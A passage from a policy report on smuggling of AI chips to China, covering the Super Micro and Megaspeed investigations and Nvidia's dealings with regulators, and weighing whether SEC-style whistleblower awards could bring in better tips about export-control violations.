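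The defendants allegedly used straw purchasers, who buy goods in their own name for someone else. The sellers believed the chips were for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. The chips went first to US warehouses, where workers relabelled them before the network shipped them as "adapters". Two of the defendants ran technology companies, one in Virginia and one in New York. Prosecutors allege that each conspired separately with employees of a logistics company in Hong Kong and an AI company in mainland China.

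Morrison Foerster's account does not say what first alerted investigators to the network. Some advocates of whistleblower rewards suppose that an insider did. This is a reasonable guess, because many people handled the goods. The warehouse workers must have known that they were changing labels, even if they did not know why, and a straw purchaser would know that he was not the real customer. But a bank could well have reported the wire transfers of more than $50 million that one defendant received, which originated in China. A customs officer could also have opened a box of adapters, or a seller could have become suspicious of a new customer.

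The plea agreement is dated 10 October 2025, seven weeks before the first of the two complaints. Investigators may therefore have learned about other members of the network from the defendant who pleaded guilty, although the dates alone do not prove this. Even if they did, they must have found him some other way.

### The March 2026 server indictment

The largest of the four cases by value involves insiders at Super Micro, an American server maker. On 19 March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people linked to the company. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. All three faced charges of conspiring to break export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to the U.S. Department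 of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The only specific figure for diversion in the Justice Department's summary is at least $510 million, for a few weeks in April and May 2025, though press reports often treat the full $2.5 billion worth as smuggled.

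The first people reported to have acted on suspicions worked in Super Micro's compliance team. They put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

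The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers to pass the company's audit in August 2025. In December they prepared some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. If the indictment is accurate, compliance staff suspected the right customer and ran the right kind of check, but a member of the company's board was working against them.

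Others could have known as well. Someone had to build thousands of replica servers, and the logistics firm's workers repacked real ones in plain boxes. A landlord named on a false lease would have known that Company-1 was not a tenant. Any of these people, or the compliance staff, could have sent a tip to BIS. The Justice Department does not say in its summary whether anyone did, or what started the investigation. It probably began before the December inspection, since prosecutors had a detailed indictment ready three months later.

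The scheme began around October 2023, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, so it lasted roughly two years. In October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, which was not among the original charges. The judge is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*, and Chang has still not appeared in court. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Sun's plea makes it more likely that a scheme of this kind existed, but no court has yet tested the evidence against Liaw.

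Super Micro is not a defendant. It said in March that it had cooperated with investigators and had learned of the indictment from prosecutors that day, as Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters. In August 2026, after an independent review, the company said its current senior managers had not known about the alleged scheme.

### How the four cases compare

Officials have credited a tip with starting the investigation in only one of the four cases. The periods below are the ones prosecutors or police allege, and shipments may have begun earlier.

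| Case and scale | Who noticed first | Insiders who could have known | Period | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore servers, $390 million | An anonymous tipster | Staff at Aperia and its customers; freight agents | November 2023 to February 2025 | Charges against five people and six companies |
| TSMC and Huawei, over 2.9 million dies | TechInsights, an outside laboratory | Staff at the front companies; perhaps TSMC's engineers and sales staff | Unclear | Possible penalty of over $1 billion |
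| Operation Gatekeeper, at least $160 million | Unknown | Warehouse workers, straw purchasers, logistics staff | 2023 to late 2025 | At least one guilty plea |
| March 2026 server indictment, about $2.5 billion in sales | Unknown, though compliance staff had doubts | Compliance staff, auditors, logistics workers, makers of the dummy servers | About October 2023 to December 2025 | One guilty plea; one defendant denies the charges and one has not appeared |

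Of the three cases with dates, the Singapore case has the shortest period, as one would expect if tips expose schemes sooner. But one case is far too few to establish this, and the police could have found the same companies at about the same time without a tip. Insiders are also easier to list afterwards than they would have been at the time. A worker who repacks servers in plain boxes may see nothing odd in it because he does not know what the export papers say.

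### Why detected cases are a poor guide

The cases the authorities have found are a small part of the trade. US agencies say they have charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor cases under the current Trump administration, according to UA.News' *US confirms investigation into Singapore’s Megaspeed*. Even the $2.5 billion in the March 2026 indictment would buy about 50,000 chips at the H100 price used above, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents. The share could be higher because some of the servers held B200s, which are newer and more powerful, or lower because prosecutors have not said that every server went to China.

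These cases are also not typical of chip smuggling as a whole. A scheme that moves hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers in a few weeks is easier to notice than one that sends a dozen at a time. US prosecutors also bring charges more readily when some of the people or goods are in the United States. Two of the smaller American cases involved companies that more careful smugglers would have avoided. One centred on a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip trade, and the other involved a Californian exporter founded 20 days after the licence requirement took effect.

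Tips may also play a larger part than public records show. BIS keeps its informants' identities confidential, and prosecutors have good reason not to mention a tip that could point to the person who sent it. Operation Gatekeeper and the March 2026 indictment may therefore have begun with undisclosed tips from insiders. The tip in Singapore is public because the minister wanted to make clear that his government had not acted at Washington's request.

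For these reasons, the known cases cannot show how much of the smuggling would be uncovered through tips. Suppose that smugglers run 100 schemes and the authorities find 20, five of them through tips. Tips would then have started a quarter of the known cases but exposed only 5 percent of all schemes. The 20 known cases would not show how many of the 80 hidden schemes tips could expose. Perhaps in half of those, a technician or freight agent has seen enough to report and would do so if the law protected him. Or the smugglers may have kept every honest outsider away, in which case a better tip line would find almost nothing.

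BIS could learn more by choosing some of its end-use checks at random. When a check found servers missing, investigators could ask who outside the scheme had noticed something, whether they had considered reporting it, and what had stopped them. The answers would cover schemes that nobody had reported, although inspectors could still miss some schemes that used convincing dummy servers.

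## The Megaspeed investigation, 2024 to 2026

A scheme can continue even after the right agency suspects it. US officials began investigating Megaspeed International, a Singapore data-centre company, in 2024 but did not put it on the Entity List until November 2026. In the meantime, it kept acquiring Nvidia's chips.

Megaspeed began in 2023 as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese games and cloud company. In the year after June 2024 it bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced chips for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a Chinese-language summary of a New York Times report from October 2025. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* puts Megaspeed's total purchases of Nvidia servers at up to $13 billion. Its customers included the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Renting computing power to Chinese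 companies was not illegal in itself, but investigators suspected that some of the hardware was going to China. Megaspeed denies this.

### What the US government has confirmed

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments issued a joint statement about the case. They do not usually comment on open investigations but wanted to correct what they called inaccurate reports, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), a law firm's account. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, after its own monitoring for diverted chips found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the departments describe as its chief executive. The Justice Department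 then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

By this account, no tip started the case, although "monitoring" could include following up on one. The departments did not say when Justice took over and did not mention the Entity List. As of 1 December 2026, there were no public charges or court filings, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

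The joint timeline also leaves out an earlier visit. In September 2024 American officials went to a data centre of Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, and found some of the chips still in their boxes. Leaving such expensive chips unused is suspicious, but the officials had no firm proof that anyone meant to send them to China.

Singapore's police date the later check to 24 June 2025, according to *House Foreign Affairs Is Pulling on a Thread That Could Unravel Much* (2026) in RedState, a conservative site that has criticised the Commerce Department's handling of the case. The police had been looking at Megaspeed and other companies since February over possible false declarations about server purchases, but said they learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only on the day of the check. If so, the two governments investigated the same company separately for about four months.

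### What Nvidia knew about the investigation

BIS could not easily have kept the case from Nvidia, because Megaspeed got its servers through Nvidia's hardware partners and Nvidia's records were an obvious place to find out how many chips Megaspeed had. But by asking for those records, BIS revealed to Nvidia which customer was under suspicion. Investigators had not yet ruled out Nvidia itself as a subject, according to IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm Linked to Jensen Huang's Alleged Spy*.

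Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, apparently knew of the investigation even before the records request. He told senators in December 2026 that he had learned of it sometime in 2024, IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'* reports. From late 2024 until early 2026 he also had a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. He told neither Nvidia's board nor the government about it, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He therefore had an undisclosed personal tie to a customer under federal investigation for more than a year. He denies giving her confidential information.

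According to ABP Live's *'Regretfully, I Do Believe'*, Alice Huang called Jensen Huang after the Singapore police questioned her and took her passport, and he then spoke to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. In late summer 2025, Teter called Kessler, the head of BIS, to ask whether the agency was involved in her detention. Unnamed officials cited in *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, a Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times, said it was not. Nvidia says Teter did not know about the relationship when he made the call.

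Teter also emailed the investigators directly in August 2025, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). He wrote that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The investigators declined to meet him and forwarded the correspondence to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case strictly according to the rules.

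Bloomberg's sources say that in the weeks after the telephone call, BIS staff were newly required to send any request to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first. The rule applied to no other chipmaker, and it gave a political appointee control over investigators' requests to the company with the most useful records. According to the sources, superiors also told staff not to mention Megaspeed or Speedmatrix in external communications. That instruction may have been meant only to keep the investigation quiet, but taken literally, it would also have prevented an agent from asking a distributor for Megaspeed's orders.

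None of this proves that Nvidia obtained a favour. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* points out that there is no evidence that Kessler ordered anyone to share information or change a finding. BIS says it follows the rules in all its enforcement. Nvidia says it talks to officials to answer their questions, share its findings and ask for guidance.

Even so, the contact could discourage an employee of Nvidia or one of its distributors from sending BIS a tip about a large customer. BIS promises to keep her name confidential, but she would also have to trust that her employer's lawyers could not identify her from their conversations with BIS's leaders. BIS could reduce this risk by asking a supplier about several customers at once, so that the request does not reveal which one it is investigating. It could also start with records the supplier does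 not control, such as customs data.

### Nvidia's count of the chips

Bloomberg used customs data of this kind to check what Nvidia had told the government. Nvidia's staff had visited 12 facilities, owned by eight companies in three Southeast Asian countries, and sent the results to BIS. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia said that everything was where it should be. Bloomberg's analysis suggested that Nvidia had left out about 50,000 chips that Megaspeed had bought through its hardware partners.

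That is more than a third of Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for all the AI chips smuggled to China in 2024, though the gap does not mean that anyone smuggled the chips. When Bloomberg asked about it in December 2025, Nvidia said it had checked additional Megaspeed warehouses and found the missing hardware, but would not say how many chips it had found. Two of the eight data-centre operators on Nvidia's list said they did not have Megaspeed's hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment on that.

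Chips in a warehouse could be waiting for a data centre to open or for shipment to Hong Kong. Inspectors cannot tell which by counting boxes, and the defendants in the March 2026 server case allegedly filled warehouses with dummies to fool inspectors. A stronger check would be to match serial numbers to sales records and repeat the inspection without notice a few weeks later. Nvidia had promised further visits to Megaspeed's sites but has declined to say whether it made any.

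The "no sell" listing is equally hard to interpret. Jensen Huang told senators that Teter made the decision after someone blocked inspections of some shipments. Yet Nvidia said in November 2025 that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and was told it did not. According to Bloomberg's source, Teter instead told a White House official in about August 2026 that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Alice Huang. That publicity began only in October 2025.

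Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, five months after the listing. Perhaps Nvidia's ban covered only its own sales, or only the parent company. Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, asked whether the ban extended to Megaspeed's subsidiaries, but the Commerce Department has not answered, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). A salesperson at the firm that filled the November order could probably explain this, but may never have known that Nvidia had such a list, because a private ban does not appear in any public register.

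### The pause and the Entity List

In late 2025 the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its own work on Megaspeed. Bloomberg's sources say that BIS has made no progress since, and that it already had enough evidence to move forward. Stanciuc writes that some officials thought Teter's contact with the agents had breached procedure and could taint the case. That may be why the Justice Department intervened, but neither department has said so.

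BIS normally works with prosecutors when a case becomes criminal, and prosecutors can have good reasons to ask it to stand back. Two teams may collect conflicting statements from the same witness, or one may alert a suspect whom the other is watching. Secrecy can hardly have been the main concern here, because Megaspeed had known about the American inquiry since June at the latest and it had been in the newspapers since October.

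A criminal investigation also did not have to keep Megaspeed off the Entity List. When BIS listed the company on 23 November 2026, it cited a significant risk of diversion, a much lower standard than proof of a crime. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November that four other agencies had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months but that "Commerce has the pen". Three days later President Trump said of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, "He might have delayed it". The pause does not explain the delay unless prosecutors specifically asked BIS not to list Megaspeed, which nobody has claimed in public.

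The listing covers seven companies, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. Apex had paid Megaspeed and other firms about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity and taken some of their assets as security, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. Alibaba calls Apex's listing an error and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

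McGuire argues that the listing has "zero effect", HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports. BIS did not apply the foreign direct product rule to Megaspeed. That rule can extend US controls to goods made abroad with American technology, including Nvidia's chips, which come mostly from factories in Taiwan and may never enter the United States. But McGuire probably overstates the point, because a rule that BIS had announced on 16 November already requires sellers to get a licence to send AI chips to most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the seven listed companies are based. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* notes that, according to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule. Responsibility for chip policy may therefore have begun to move away from the Commerce Department.

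The delay exposes a weakness in how BIS handles any tip about a powerful company. Kessler runs the agency that receives the tip, and he answers to a secretary whose department also promotes American business. Nvidia's chief executive says he gave $25 million towards the president's new White House ballroom. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the Senate Banking Committee that Trump and Lutnick's family hold Nvidia shares (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). These ties give an insider at Nvidia a reason to doubt that BIS would act on her report, though they do not show that anyone interfered with the case. Requiring a record of every order to pause an investigation, with the reasons and the official's name, would at least let someone else review the decision later.

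### Testimony to Congress in December 2026

House members interviewed Nvidia's Jensen Huang behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours on 1 December and Teter on 2 December. At a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang conceded that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China, and said the culprit might be a "customers' customers' customer" in the supply chain. He said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating. Warren said that Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in a data-centre project in Shanghai.

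The House members heard different accounts of who at Nvidia was responsible for preventing diversion. Huang reportedly told them that Teter was "really in charge" of compliance. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, quoted in Engadget's *US lawmakers say NVIDIA lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang's testimony*, Teter said that nobody really was. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, also said the two men had contradicted each other, but Nvidia's spokesman said Teter's testimony built on Huang's, according to CBS News' *Nvidia lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang in interview, GOP chairman says*. The interviews were private, so outsiders have only these summaries.

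Nvidia has since appointed a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, both new posts, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. The company has also deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), a report on Huang's opening statement by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Nvidia presumably cannot learn much from the software about chips that are still in their boxes. The board committee could matter more, provided the compliance officer can take a concern about the chief executive directly to it.

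Meeks also said that the White House had told Teter to be "thoughtful" in his testimony, which he took as an attempt to influence it. On the day of the Senate hearing, Trump wrote that Congress should end its inquiry if it found nothing.

### Where a stalled case can go

Meeks said that concerns about diversion of the H200 chips that Nvidia had shipped to China under licence had come in through a hotline inside the company, so at least one person seems to have reported internally. Teter had testified that he knew of no checks on those chips after delivery. It is not public whether anyone also used the hotline to report Megaspeed. In *Where was Nvidia's security team?*, Loizos asked the company what its security staff had known and whether anyone had raised concerns, but got no answer. An employee who did report Megaspeed internally in 2025 would have been relying on a company whose chief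 executive had a secret relationship with one of its executives. She could not have known that, and the hotline's staff may not have known it either.

Four people familiar with the Commerce Department's enforcement arm told CBS News that Lutnick and Kessler had regularly obstructed investigations into foreign firms suspected of selling Nvidia's chips to China. One of them said that officials had cut back 50 or 60 investigations after meetings with Nvidia's executives. Investigators became so frustrated that they began taking cases to the FBI. A spokesman for Lutnick calls the claims of interference "completely false".

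All four spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, so readers cannot judge how much each saw. Their account fits the Super Micro case, which a former law enforcement official told CBS began with BIS and reached the FBI only later. He did not say what first drew BIS's attention to the company. If he is right, a second agency helped turn a stalled case into the largest chip-smuggling indictment so far.

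But this route depended on investigators who knew that their cases had stalled and whom to call at the FBI. A data-centre technician who sent BIS a tip about Megaspeed in mid-2025 would have known neither, since BIS does not promise to tell people what happens to their reports. He could guard against a stalled case by sending the same information to the FBI from the start. BIS could also forward serious tips itself, because the law already requires export enforcement agencies to share relevant information. The drawback is that more people would then know the sender's name.

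Foreign police are another possibility, but they may need American help, and Singapore says it got little after asking in September 2025. Singapore's police did not find enough evidence that Alice Huang had made false statements about server purchases. They gave her a stern warning for deliberately playing down her role at Megaspeed, and the government has barred her from the country, according to HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞*. Megaspeed says that in 2026 Singapore closed its investigation into alleged diversion without acting against the company, but the Singaporean government says it is still investigating Megaspeed and six people.

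Congress can demand answers from officials an ordinary tipster cannot reach. Mast has asked Kessler for the results of every end-use check on AI chips in Asia, including any that the Commerce Department cancelled. The records could help confirm or refute what the CBS sources say. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he fails to appear on 17 December, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. But most stalled cases will not attract this kind of attention. These demands came about a year after the reported pause, and only once the chief executive's relationship had become a public scandal.

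The press accounts do not mention a complaint to the Commerce Department's inspector general, who can investigate alleged interference without permission from Lutnick or Kessler. Someone may still have filed one, since inspectors general generally keep complainants' identities confidential.

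## The US securities regulator's awards and the research on them

None of these routes would have paid an employee for reporting Megaspeed. People who want to pay for tips about chip smuggling usually model their proposals on a programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. Congress created the programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and by mid-2025 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion under it, according to Grunewald.

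He gives the example of Merrill Lynch, Bank of America's brokerage, which used accounting tricks to withdraw billions of dollars of customers' money for its own trading. Insiders reported it, and in 2016 Merrill paid $415 million to settle. Two years later the SEC awarded three anonymous whistleblowers a total of $83 million, a fifth of the settlement.

### Who can get an award

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out the conditions for an award. The whistleblower must come forward voluntarily, before the SEC or another listed authority asks about the subject. The information must be original and lead to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. The SEC then has to pay between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects, so there is no payment if it collects nothing. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower had explained a complicated group of companies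 to investigators and identified the main witnesses, but no money had been collected by the time of the final order.

Outsiders can also qualify, including investors, short-sellers and anyone whose original analysis of public information leads to a case, according to Silver Law Group (2026), a firm that represents whistleblowers. Under a similar scheme for chips, an analyst who traced suspicious shipments through trade records might claim an award. Compliance officers and auditors can generally claim only if they tell their superiors and then wait 120 days, or if they have good reason to think that investors will suffer serious harm or that the company will obstruct an investigation. The same rule in export control would have restricted the Super Micro compliance staff who put Company-1's orders on hold.

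Anyone who wants to stay anonymous must file through a lawyer, and has to tell the SEC who they are before it pays them. Many of these lawyers charge only if the client wins an award, so a technician can afford one but may not find one willing to take a small or doubtful case.

When a case passes $1 million, the SEC posts a notice, and whistleblowers have 90 days to apply. Applicants can contest the staff's preliminary decision before the commission makes a final one. They can appeal a refusal to a federal court, but not the percentage awarded if it is within the legal range. In one such appeal, in May 2026, a court told the SEC to reconsider a claim because it had not properly explained its refusal (Corso (2026), in *DC Circ. Says SEC Whistleblower Denial Doesn't Pass Muster*). In September the same court ruled against a man who had told a journalist about possible foreign bribery but went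 to the SEC only when its investigation was well under way (Corso (2026), in *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*). Much of what the public knows about chip smuggling comes from people who talked to reporters, and under rules like these, such people could lose their claim to an award by going to a reporter first.

### How the SEC sets the amount

Since December 2020 the SEC has presumed that a whistleblower should get the full 30 percent if that comes to no more than $5 million and nothing counts against them. For larger awards, it weighs how much the information mattered and how much the whistleblower helped afterwards. The SEC can raise the percentage if the breach took place partly abroad, because it would have had more trouble finding the breach alone. It can also raise the percentage for whistleblowers who reported inside the company first, although it does not require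 this.

The SEC lowers an award if the whistleblower waited too long to report or took part in the wrongdoing. In fiscal 2025 it cut eight awards for delay and four because the whistleblower had participated or profited. It cut none for interference with a company's internal reporting system.

The SEC pays awards from a separate Investor Protection Fund, which is financed entirely by sanctions on wrongdoers. The fund held about $319 million at the end of September 2025. The SEC therefore doesn't need to ask Congress for money each time it owes a large award, and the awards do not reduce what harmed investors get back.

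### Contracts that silence employees

An award is of little use to an employee who has agreed not to talk to the authorities. A 2011 SEC rule forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible breach, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC first used the rule against an employer in 2015. The engineering company KBR paid $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could be fired if they discussed the matter without the legal department's permission. In 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over agreements that discouraged its clients from going to the SEC.

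Such cases were "notably absent" from the SEC's results for fiscal 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s FY 2025 Enforcement Results*. A change of priorities is a likelier reason than companies cleaning up their contracts, because the firm's lawyers note that other kinds of case also dropped out under new leadership. BIS has no equivalent rule. The salesperson in the invented order has probably signed a confidentiality agreement and may well believe it stops her from sending anyone the end-user statement.

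### Tips and awards since 2023

The table draws mainly on National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*. The SEC's fiscal years end on 30 September. The last column excludes some very large sums, such as $235 million in 2026 that a court treated as already satisfied in another case.

| Fiscal year | Tips | Awards | People who received awards | Money the SEC ordered wrongdoers to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
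| 2023 | 18,000 | about $600 million | 68 | $4.9 billion |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 47 | about $3.6 billion |
| 2025 | 27,000 | about $60 million | 48 | about $2.7 billion |
| 2026 | 26,000 | about $158 million | 65 | about $860 million |

Annual totals vary widely because a few awards dominate them. One award of $279 million made up nearly half the 2023 total. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, welcomes the recovery later in the year but thinks the agency has become "more stingy". Smoak's law firm represents whistleblowers and so has an interest in larger awards.

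The last column may matter more for the next few years, because awards lag behind the cases that produce them and the SEC is bringing far fewer cases, 348 in 2026 against 784 in 2023. If tips had led to every 2026 case and the SEC collected all $860 million, awards at the maximum rate of 30 percent would total $258 million. Tips lead to only some cases, so the real total will be much lower unless related cases by other authorities add to it.

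Few people who send a tip ever see money. In 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 people and refused 275.

Most tips come from inside the United States. In fiscal 2025, the most tips from abroad came from Canada, the United Kingdom, Italy, Germany and China. China's place on the list gives some hope that insiders there would also report on chips, though telling an American agency about a stock fraud is presumably less dangerous than telling it how a Chinese AI developer gets its servers.

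The SEC's 2025 report gives no waiting times, but its accounts show a lag between award and payment. The fund paid out $170 million in a year when the SEC granted only about $60 million in awards. The Merrill whistleblowers waited two years after the settlement, on top of the time the investigation took.

### Whether awards bring in more and better information

The best-known evidence predates the SEC's awards. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, a 2010 paper by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, more than the SEC or the auditors did. The share was 41 percent in health care, where insiders can win money under the False Claims Act because the government is a major customer, and 14 percent in other industries.

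The large gap is consistent with money encouraging people to report fraud, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the reward from the many other differences between health care and other industries. One difference is that health care fraud has more witnesses. A nurse or billing clerk can see that a hospital is charging for treatment nobody received, while few people at a manufacturer see how it books its revenue.

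*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, a 2021 study by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, used differences in how favourably federal courts in different regions treated whistleblowers' claims under the False Claims Act. Where the financial incentive was stronger, insiders filed more lawsuits, the government joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in settlements. If money had mainly attracted people with weak claims, those shares should have fallen. But filing a lawsuit takes far more effort than filling in a web form, so the result may not apply to tips.

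Andrew Call and colleagues studied government cases over false financial statements from 1978 to 2012 and found that penalties were heavier, prison sentences longer and proceedings quicker to begin when a whistleblower was involved. Nearly all of that period came before the awards, so their 2018 paper gives little evidence about whether paying whistleblowers helps. Even the effect of whistleblowers themselves is uncertain, because insiders may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would draw heavier penalties anyway.

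Some experiments suggest that rewards can discourage reporting. For *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel gave more than 2,000 American employees descriptions of wrongdoing at work and varied the legal incentive to report it. When people found the conduct seriously wrong, a small reward could be less effective than no reward, apparently because it made a moral act look like a low-paid transaction. In a 2020 laboratory study, Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo found that rewards clearly increased reporting, with no substantial effect of this kind. Neither experiment put participants' careers at risk. An offer of $500 might put off a freight agent who cares about export controls, but an offer of $5 million is less likely to.

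In 2014, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority looked at the American schemes and told Parliament that they had found no empirical evidence that payments increased the number or quality of tips. That conclusion was defensible at the time, when the SEC programme was only three years old and had received about 3,000 tips in its first full year. The annual number has since grown almost ninefold, and the False Claims Act study has appeared. The growth alone is weak evidence that awards increase tips, because online forms, cryptocurrency scams and publicity would have added tips even without awards.

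### Whether awards deter fraud

A whistleblower programme could deter fraud even if it produced no good tips, because managers might fear being reported. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested this in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, published in 2022. Insiders at some companies could already earn rewards before 2010, because state pension funds owned shares in those companies and state laws rewarded insiders who exposed fraud against the state. The Dodd-Frank awards changed little for those companies, so they served as a comparison group. The likelihood of accounting fraud at companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards fell by 12 to 22 percent relative to that group.

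This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison of fraud before and after 2010, when markets were recovering and Congress was changing many rules at once. It still depends on the assumption that fraud would otherwise have followed the same trend in both groups, and companies that state pension funds choose to hold may differ from the rest. Researchers also must infer fraud from cases that come to light or from suspicious accounts. An award programme that helps expose more fraud could therefore make fraud look more common even while deterring some.

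Grunewald cites research suggesting that the programme also deterred insider trading and led companies to strengthen their compliance. He calls the programme's effect on lawbreaking "understudied", and IAPS describes the lessons as tentative.

### Internal reporting and careers

Three-quarters of whistleblowers in fiscal 2021 had tried internal channels before they went to the SEC, according to IAPS. This is evidence against companies' long-standing fear that employees would hide problems from them and report to the government for a reward. The SEC's rules encourage internal reporting. If an employee goes to the SEC within 120 days of reporting internally, the SEC treats her tip as if it had received it on the date of her internal report. She can still receive an award if the company then reports itself.

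The figure does not show how many would have reported internally without the awards. If nine in ten had done so before 2010, three-quarters would be a decline. The figure also leaves out employees who reported only to their company, perhaps because the company fixed the problem.

Reporting often harms a career. In 82 percent of the cases where Dyck, Morse and Zingales could name the employee, that person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Those cases predate Dodd-Frank, and an employee whose name became public was probably at greater risk than one who stayed anonymous. Even so, the SEC acknowledges that some of the people who shared a $12 million award in 2025 had suffered hardship because they reported.

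An award may make up for this harm. The average in fiscal 2026 was about $2.4 million per person, though a few large awards raise that figure and lawyers take a share. Most tipsters get nothing and may suffer the same harm at work. An award also comes years after a dismissal, too late for the bills due in the meantime.

### Objections to paying for tips

Anyone can submit a tip through a web form, and two individuals submitted about 12,000 of the SEC's 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025 and more than 14,000 the year before. Without theirs, the number of tips still rose, from roughly 10,000 to 15,000. It is less clear whether the new tips are any good. According to *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026), whistleblowers' lawyers say that AI is causing a surge in tips, some of which may become "compelling" cases. But AI also makes it easy to write long, plausible accusations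 with no evidence behind them.

Whistleblowers must declare under penalty of perjury that their information is truthful. The SEC can also bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people in 2025. Supporters describe this as a ban on people who file frivolous reports, but it applies to award claims, so it saves time at the end of the process without reducing the number of tips at the beginning. The SEC can absorb the volume better than BIS could. It handled a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds in 2025, according to JD Supra's *SEC FY 2025 Enforcement Results Reveal Changing Priorities*. A chip programme that drew even 2,000 tips a year would add about 13 leads to each BIS agent's existing backlog.

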